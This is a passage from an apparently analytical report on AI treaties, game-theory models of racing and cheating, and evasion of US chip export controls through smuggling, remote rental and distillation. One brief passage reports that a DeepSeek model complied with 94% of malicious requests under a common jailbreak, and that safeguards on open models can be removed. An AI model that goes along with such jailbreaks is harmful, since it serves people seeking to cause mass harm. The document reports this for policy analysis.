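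Scher and colleagues would wait for several signs of safety, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are more closely tied to the actual danger, but they are hard to test. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Raising a treaty's limit on the basis of the first trial would have been too soon.

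States also need a way to leave the agreement early, because a state that cannot leave may cheat. Scher's draft lets a member withdraw after 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Suppose this equipment is worth $200 billion to a government that has decided to build forbidden models. Leaving would cost it the full $200 billion. If it stayed and cheated, with a 50% chance of detection and a $300 billion penalty, the expected cost would be $150 billion, so cheating would be cheaper and would let it keep the chips it needs. To make open withdrawal the better choice, the other members would have to raise the expected penalty above $200 billion or make leaving less costly.

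Finke favours an easier exit, with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances such as an outsider catching up. That is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. An easy exit is dangerous because a state can prepare quietly, give notice and start training four months later. Other members who suspect this will prepare too.

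The two plans also treat deadlock differently. Scher's treaty has no end date, and both Washington and Beijing would have to consent to relaxing its limits, so either could keep them in force indefinitely. Finke's agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties did not accept those conditions, the agreement would end unless they agreed to a two-year extension. This would favour the state most eager to resume development, which could end the limits by refusing every proposal. If the risk is as grave as both works assume, limits that continue by default are safer, but it is harder to persuade a government to accept them if it fears it could never leave.

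### Concessions and replies

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They sketch a six-stage path that starts with joint declarations and early exchanges of information. The second stage includes secure lines between American and Chinese officials, so the incident channel would be a small part of it. In the same stage, the two countries would also tell each other every year where their data centres are and what their most dangerous systems can do, which takes far more trust than a hotline.

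They also concede that a government could abuse the treaty's powers to gather chips in a few places, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. This will persuade only those who already expect superintelligence soon. They suggest narrow powers, openness and shared control between countries as safeguards. But two governments, one of them a one-party state, would hold control at the top of the treaty, and either might be a regime actor.

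A shorter pause would be less burdensome, and some developers hope that AI will quickly solve the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. They think AI systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to do alignment research, and stronger ones may be dangerous before they finish it.

Their case for accepting such drawbacks depends on how large the danger is. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more once AI outperforms people at everything. Most respondents gave a lower figure. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably prefer a weaker agreement with fewer drawbacks.

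Other critics think the draft is too mild because it leaves the chips in existence, so a state that openly broke the treaty could use them at once. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues preferred to keep the benefits of existing AI, and trusted inspectors and the threat of punishment to prevent a sudden breakout.

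The 2025 proposal allows existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That choice looks riskier now. The proposal also warns that once AI could automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and use is far harder to monitor. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point is near. If governments adopted the 2025 text unchanged, they would ban the research without a reliable way to notice when a permitted model was doing it.

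## Why would a state or company break rules that protect everyone?

A rule that makes everyone safer can still be worth breaking, because a state or company that cheats keeps what it gains while still benefiting from others' restraint. How tempting this is depends on what it would win by racing alone, how dangerous racing is, and what each side believes about the other. Researchers have modeled these factors as simple games, but they disagree about which game describes AI.

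### The payoffs from cheating

Suppose two countries agree to limit their AI development. Each can then restrain itself or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for each country, with higher numbers better.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by keeping it too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by keeping the agreement. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

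Detection can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose the other country discovers the cheating with probability p and then races too, so that both get 1. The cheat can expect 4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p, which is 4 − 3p. This is more than the 3 it would get from restraint unless p is at least 1/3. (The deterrence condition p × F > G gives the same threshold, with a gain of 1 from cheating and a loss of 3 on discovery.)

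Catching one cheat in three might be enough for many agreements. But suppose the lone racer's prize is 10, because the winner would dominate the other country militarily. A cheat can then expect 10 − 9p, so the chance of being caught, p, must reach 7/9, or about 78%, to deter cheating. With a prize of 100, p would have to be about 98%.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because a hurried developer may lose control of its model. A country that expects the other to hold back now prefers to hold back too, since 3 is more than 2. If it expects the other to race, it still prefers to race, since 1 is more than 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when q is 50% or more. If both countries are that confident, neither has a reason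 to cheat.

This second game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think AI competition between countries looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In their view, part of the prize is avoiding mistakes, such as escalation caused by one side overestimating the threat from the other. Inspection is still needed in a stag hunt, but mainly for reassurance. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

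### Which game is AI?

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that limits on developing and releasing frontier models can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them. Their case needs both claims because restraint is rational in either game only if each country can learn what the other is doing.

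Others had already argued the opposite. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so any arms-control deal would be extremely unstable. Earlier in 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people who fear superintelligence think building it is the same as using it. If a rival secretly builds a superintelligence and it works, it is too late to retaliate. Ash concluded that countries will race unless they think the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

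*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both and replies with a model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. Winning the race with a controllable system is worth W, and losing to one means a loss of W. With probability P the winner loses control, and both sides lose D. A country that builds alone therefore expects (1 − P) × W − P × D. Pausing together is better when this is less than 0, which happens when P is greater than W / (W + D). Ash's figure of 50% is right only if disaster is as bad as winning is good. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

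Passing the threshold makes an agreement possible, but a country must also be confident enough that its rival will keep it. In this model, the required confidence is (1 − P) × W / (P × D). The table shows the result for several values of P when a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1, D = 9).

| Chance that the winner loses control | Value of building alone (a joint pause is worth 0) | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to pause |
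|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 11% | −0.1 | 90% |
| 20% | −1 | 44% |
| 50% | −4 | 11% |

Just above the threshold, then, an agreement needs almost complete trust or very good inspection. The two sides may also disagree about the risk, and one sceptical government is enough to prevent restraint. Suppose that in the earlier game racing alone is worth 2 to the United States, which fears losing control, but 4 to China, which does not. China will race whatever the United States does, so the United States does best to race too, and both get 1.

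The values of W and D are also open to dispute. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning far more than the model assumes. On the other side, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments may overestimate what they would win, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most human mental work.)

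*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that players who fear coming second will race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The LessWrong model shows how this could happen. If a country's rival is certain to build, the country faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it builds too, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision and only the wish not to lose matters. But the model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two hurried projects are riskier than one, joining the race makes a country's own destruction more likely, and a large enough catastrophe would again be a reason to stay out.

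Some of the disagreement comes from what the models allow countries to do. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, assume that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI and that each country chooses only whether to speed up at the expense of safety, which rules out a ban. Even so, they find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeating the game and allowing pre-emptive strikes both make the rivalry worse, but adding a shared existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. The two sides therefore agree on more than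 their titles suggest, and differ mainly over how much a country would gain by being first and how great the danger is, which no experiment can safely settle.

### More teams and better information

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 would have a 30% chance of causing one.

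Teams in the model also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the range of capability is as wide as the range of safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
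|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger because each has a smaller chance of winning. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, so a team that will probably lose has less reason to be careful. Less enmity between teams helps a great deal, especially when there are only two.

More surprisingly, knowing how far behind a rival is can be dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leading team learns that the second team is 0.2 behind. The leader cuts its safety to 0.2, the highest level at which its rival could not overtake it even by abandoning safety. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the leader had been 0.9 ahead, it could have kept its safety at 0.9.

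A later analysis, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that this result holds only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. Otherwise, knowing where rivals stand does more good than harm, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose only once, so no team can respond to another's caution with its own. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which firms can respond to each other. Their paper, *Racing to Ruin*, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In the paper's model, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and every step risks a disaster that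 ends both businesses. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be one that never stops.

If trust is low, both firms race until disaster is certain. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring lets a firm show its rival that it has stopped, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. At moderate trust, a partial improvement in monitoring can therefore keep firms from stopping early when they otherwise would have, while a further improvement would lead them to stop early again.

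*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can pause and restart development while safety research catches up. It finds that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, although racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Restraint is harder when firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Developers keep their newest models in-house, so inspecting them before release would help. Together, the two papers suggest that inspectors should report whether a rival is keeping to the limits but be more careful about revealing how close it is to the lead.

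### What each evader wants

**A rival power may cheat because it fears being second.** According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If such a deal made mutual restraint in the first game worth 2 to China instead of 3, the chance of detection needed to stop it cheating would double, from 1/3 to 2/3.

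The size of the gap matters in two opposite ways. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, a leader and a laggard, that each choose to pause or to race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. When they are almost level, both are most tempted to cut corners. When one is well ahead, it may pause out of caution while the laggard takes the opportunity to overtake. The model also has cases in which both states prefer to pause, if they fear a loss of control enough, but Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for this looks limited at present. (Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

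Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends that democracies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly because a close race would pressure developers to skip safety work. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. Even if that is true of talks, a binding deal that preserved the lead would give China a strong motive to refuse or cheat. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and only then do both slow down. A real agreement could copy this by letting China narrow the gap under inspection, but few American politicians would vote for it.

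**An isolated regime that wants security.** North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite the sanctions it could expect. A regime like this values its own survival far more than the world's approval, and advanced AI could help it hack its enemies and watch its citizens. It also has less to lose if caught, because other countries have already cut off most of its trade. If discovery left it with 3 in the first game instead of 1, cheating would be the better choice unless detection were certain. Its main weakness is a lack of chips, so it would probably find it easier to steal a frontier model than to train one.

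**A small state could sell lax rules.** Panama and Liberia earn money by registering foreign-owned ships, and a small country could offer AI developers a similar service. Suppose a country with 0.1% of the world's population earned $2 billion a year by hosting developers that other countries had banned. If their work added $100 billion a year in expected harm, spread evenly over the world's people, the host would bear only $100 million of it. Since the host wants income and has no quarrel with anyone, other countries might be able to pay it to change its laws. It also depends on foreign suppliers for chips, which makes it easier to influence than a great power.

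A limit on AI development tends to keep companies in their current order, which favors the leader and gives the others a reason to break it. A company in fourth place may run out of money before it gets another chance to catch up. If it will probably fail anyway, it has little to lose from a forbidden training run, because its investors keep the gains if the run succeeds and the law can take little more from a bankrupt company. Its public statements may not reveal this incentive. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, yet Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, both supported Amodei's call to slow down. They gave up nothing by supporting it, since no binding limit followed.

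**Some groups cannot be deterred by any penalty.** A sect like Aum Shinrikyo may want mass death, so the risk of a shared catastrophe gives it no reason for restraint. The threat of prison means little to people who expect to die. Such a group could not afford to train a frontier model, but it might not need to if a developer publishes a capable one. Anthropic points out that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. It also cites American government tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek but did not run the tests. Governments can stop such a group only by keeping dangerous models and materials away from it or by catching it in time.

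### Washington and Beijing in September 2026

Both governments rejected the companies' call for a slowdown within days. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and wrote on 14 September that the United States was "leading China, and all others". His reasoning fits the prisoner's dilemma, with a very large prize for the winner. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that he also thought regulation could let China overtake America, so he saw restraint as a loss even if China kept to the rules.

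David Sacks argued that AI differs from the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War because "we don't have trust and we can't verify," as he put it on Fox News. If violations could not be detected, p would be zero and no agreement could survive in the first game. But Sacks gave no evidence for this, and Singer makes the weaker claim that the science of verification is at an early stage and nobody yet knows what it can do. Sacks has also expressed the fear of becoming second, saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

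China's foreign ministry called the slowdown proposals "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* said they were meant to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The containment charge has some basis, since Amodei wanted the United States to keep its export controls during any slowdown. But that objection concerns the terms of a deal, which negotiators could change. The fearmongering charge is harder to answer because it disputes the danger itself. According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), Chinese companies have less computing power and think runaway self-improvement is still far off. Chinese officials seem to agree, and worry more about political unrest, deepfakes and harm to children. A government with that view sees little risk in racing and much to gain from catching up.

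These positions may change. Leicht and Singer attribute the Chinese reply to geopolitics and suggest that Beijing could reconsider if its own companies' models began to show signs of catastrophic risk. In the same week as the rejection, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke of "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. Both governments were preparing for a summit, where neither wanted to appear eager for a deal.

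China's account of the talks at that summit said that "AI must be kept under human control". But War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel would not restrain either country's AI and include no way to verify or enforce commitments. Countries in either game could accept such measures, so the agreement is little evidence of whether they would accept real limits.

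The rivalry also helps people whom neither government can deter. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States needed to develop more open-source models to counter China's. If the two countries compete by giving away increasingly capable models, groups that want to cause a catastrophe will get them too.

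## How have limits on AI been evaded so far?

No treaty limits AI yet, so the best evidence on evasion comes from the export controls that the United States has imposed on AI chips since October 2022. China never agreed to these controls, and its companies have strong reasons to get around them. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of the computing power inside China by the end of 2025, and Chinese developers have obtained additional computing power legally. China still has far less computing power than the United States.

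### The rules and their reversals

Nobody may send the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence from the US Commerce Department. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but the US claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers use American technology. Commerce can also put a company on its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell that company American technology, and Commerce normally refuses.

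US rules on chip exports to China have changed often. The Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023, and Nvidia sold China a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The main conditions, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, are that the exporter must show that American buyers won't go short, the Chinese buyer must adopt compliance procedures, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, according to Lau and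 colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Some of the resistance came from Beijing, with Chinese customs officials initially blocking the chips, according to reports cited by TIME.

### Estimates of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The researchers drew on reports from six news outlets and found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. They chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, then ran a simulation many times using values from those ranges. At the median, smuggled chips made up about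 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models, published a newer, higher estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. Adding up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, then adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, gave about 530,000. Multiplying the number of dealers in China by the amount each probably sells gave about 700,000.

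The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI used a central guess of about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If investigators had found 150,000 chips that really did reach China, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and fewer than 190,000 at 80%. The estimate also depends heavily on two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed. They account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the known cases, and no court has established how much of that reached China.

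The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same two years. Its estimate and Epoch AI's are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS method. Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though errors in the records could account for some of it.

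Documents that name individual chips show much smaller totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million in total, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. These figures are a minimum because C4ADS counted only chips in the records it could find. The much larger estimates depend on assumptions about what such records miss.

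### Prosecutions

The table shows the main criminal cases. The sums for people who have not pleaded guilty are allegations.

| Case | Goods involved | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | $160.8 million of chips bought or sought; about $50 million reached China | The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan, United States | More than $30 million of equipment, which agents seized | Prosecutors charged both men in late 2025 |
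| Super Micro associates, United States | $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted within weeks | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant yet to appear |
| California man, United States | $300 million of servers | Prosecutors charged him around the start of October 2026 |
| Eight people, Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly went to China | Prosecutors charged them in August 2026; the case is in court |

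Prosecutors described Hsu's conviction as the first for diverting AI chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). They said his company had almost no assets and that the scheme received more than $50 million from companies and people linked to China. The estimate of what reached China comes from Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

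The Super Micro case is far larger. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user but sent many of them on to China. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection.

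Ting-Wei Sun, a Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea does not prove the case against Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, who denies the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

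In Taiwan, the people accused of illegally reselling high-end servers to mainland China include a manager at Nvidia's local branch and an employee of Super Micro's subsidiary. 聯合新聞網's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪* reports that the scheme fell apart when customs officers demanded an export licence for the last 56 servers. Another defendant, who worked for the data centre meant to house the servers, has denied guilt in court. Nvidia says it found no sign that its employees knew of the diversion.

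These cases show how weak deterrence has been. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so $100 million of servers could bring a profit of $50 million to $100 million before costs. If the authorities catch a quarter of such schemes, deterring them takes a penalty as bad for the smuggler as losing more than $200 million to $400 million. Prison adds a lot to the penalty, since conspiring to break the export control law carries up to 20 years. But the final buyers in China risk little, because reselling restricted chips there is legal. The Commerce Department also had only about $55 million a year to enforce export controls, while CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases.

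### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. Trade records reviewed by Bloomberg show that it bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, much of which it rented to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling mainly because it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, but Epoch AI says it is also possible that none went there.

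US officials began looking into the company in 2024. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

On 29 October 2026 the same newspaper reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. (They are not related.) On 8 November Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her, and he resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump lobbied for his return. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List the same day.

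That listing does not prove smuggling. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* quotes the official reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, which has a unit on the list, denies that the unit ever diverted restricted chips. China calls the spying claim a smear, and no court has ruled on it. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* cites a person familiar with the investigations as saying that Jensen Huang is not a target.

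Experts also disagree about the listing's effect. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, complained that Commerce had left out a designation that extends such listings to chips made abroad. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. The listing came late anyway, since Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

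### Ways round without smuggling

Chinese developers can use restricted chips without importing them, by using data centres abroad. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. American rules have generally allowed customers in China to rent chips abroad, with some restrictions on who can rent them and for what purpose. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that China had remote access to the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The institute expected this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, nearly a third of China's total compute at that point.

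That forecast came before the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on renting chips abroad on 16 November. Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to ship high-end chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. The licence requirement for new shipments does not by itself stop anyone from renting chips that are already there. Congress is considering a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

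A company can evade limits by moving its registration as well as its engineers. The Chinese company in the Malaysian case had previously rented the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore became stricter, the data centre's owner asked the company to register in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware. One remedy is to check who owns a customer instead of where it is registered. Chhabra (2025) testified in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Anthropic refuses customers anywhere in the world if companies based in China hold a majority stake in them. Host countries can also help. Malaysia plans to tell its data centres not to serve the seven firms that Commerce listed in November.

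Developers can also cheaply train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to train a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. They published their method and restricted Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models. Whether a competitor who ignores such terms breaks any law, or only a contract, is disputed.

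*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months if nobody copied. Copying cuts this by about half. The estimate is uncertain because outsiders can't see how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copied answers and how much from its developer's own research.

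Published weights are even harder to control. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's licence forbade military use. Meta could object but could not take the model back. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and soon published its weights. American critics accuse Moonshot of training it partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand and of copying American models' answers. China's embassy calls the accusations entirely unfounded. If they are true, anyone can now download a model made this way, and punishing Moonshot would not change that. However, a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 much weaker at hacking than the newest American models.

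### China's models and its chips

Despite the controls, China's best models are only about six and a half months behind America's. China is much further behind in chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much electricity the chips could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to reach the figure. They used the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators as a rough check.

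Although Horinger is only seven per cent the size of the largest site, running at 40% of capacity it could perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about five weeks. A country can therefore train frontier models with far fewer chips than its rival, though it can train fewer models and serve fewer users.

Chinese factories will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not even meet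 demand in China.

The controls are only one cause of this gap. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories lack compute partly because they have less money. Goldman Sachs expected the biggest American technology companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. The controls have also given Chinese buyers a reason to turn to Huawei, which overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute after the United States restricted the H20. That will weaken American leverage if Huawei solves its memory problem. But foreign chips still matter a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

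### Lessons for a wider agreement

Export controls can work even if some chips leak, because their aim is to keep a rival behind. A treaty that bans training above a fixed limit can withstand less smuggling, and how much depends on the limit. According to Epoch AI, about 1,776 H100s reached China in the Hao Global case. Running at 40% of capacity, they would pass the 10^24 FLOP ban proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 16 days, but would need almost 45 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP ban in *A Narrow Path*. One modest smuggling ring could therefore defeat the stricter ban but would pose little threat to the looser one.

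The smuggled chips would also be a problem from the first day of a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose requiring members to declare large groups of chips, but hundreds of thousands of smuggled ones may already be in China, with no reliable record of who has them. Owners who bought them on the grey market might hesitate to declare them, so an amnesty would probably help.

A treaty should be easier to enforce than the export controls in one respect. Beijing now has no duty to stop Chinese companies from buying smuggled chips, but if it joined an agreement, it would have to police those buyers. This would help only if Beijing kept its word, because a government that wanted to cheat could use the same brokers and front companies.

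The agreement would also have to include the countries that chips pass through and those where they run. When Singapore became stricter, business moved to Malaysia, and it could move again to any country outside the agreement. Rules on who owns chips would have to cover who rents them too. Inspectors would need to confirm that the machines they are shown are real and working, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared replicas for a company audit and a government inspection.

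Governments can also weaken their own limits by granting exemptions. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 880,000 H200s that Commerce had approved by May 2026 had more computing power than Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025. If a treaty let each member grant exemptions alone, a few licences could weaken its limits more than years of smuggling. Members would need a say in each other's exemptions, or at least prompt notice of them.

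## What does the record of arms control show about cheating?

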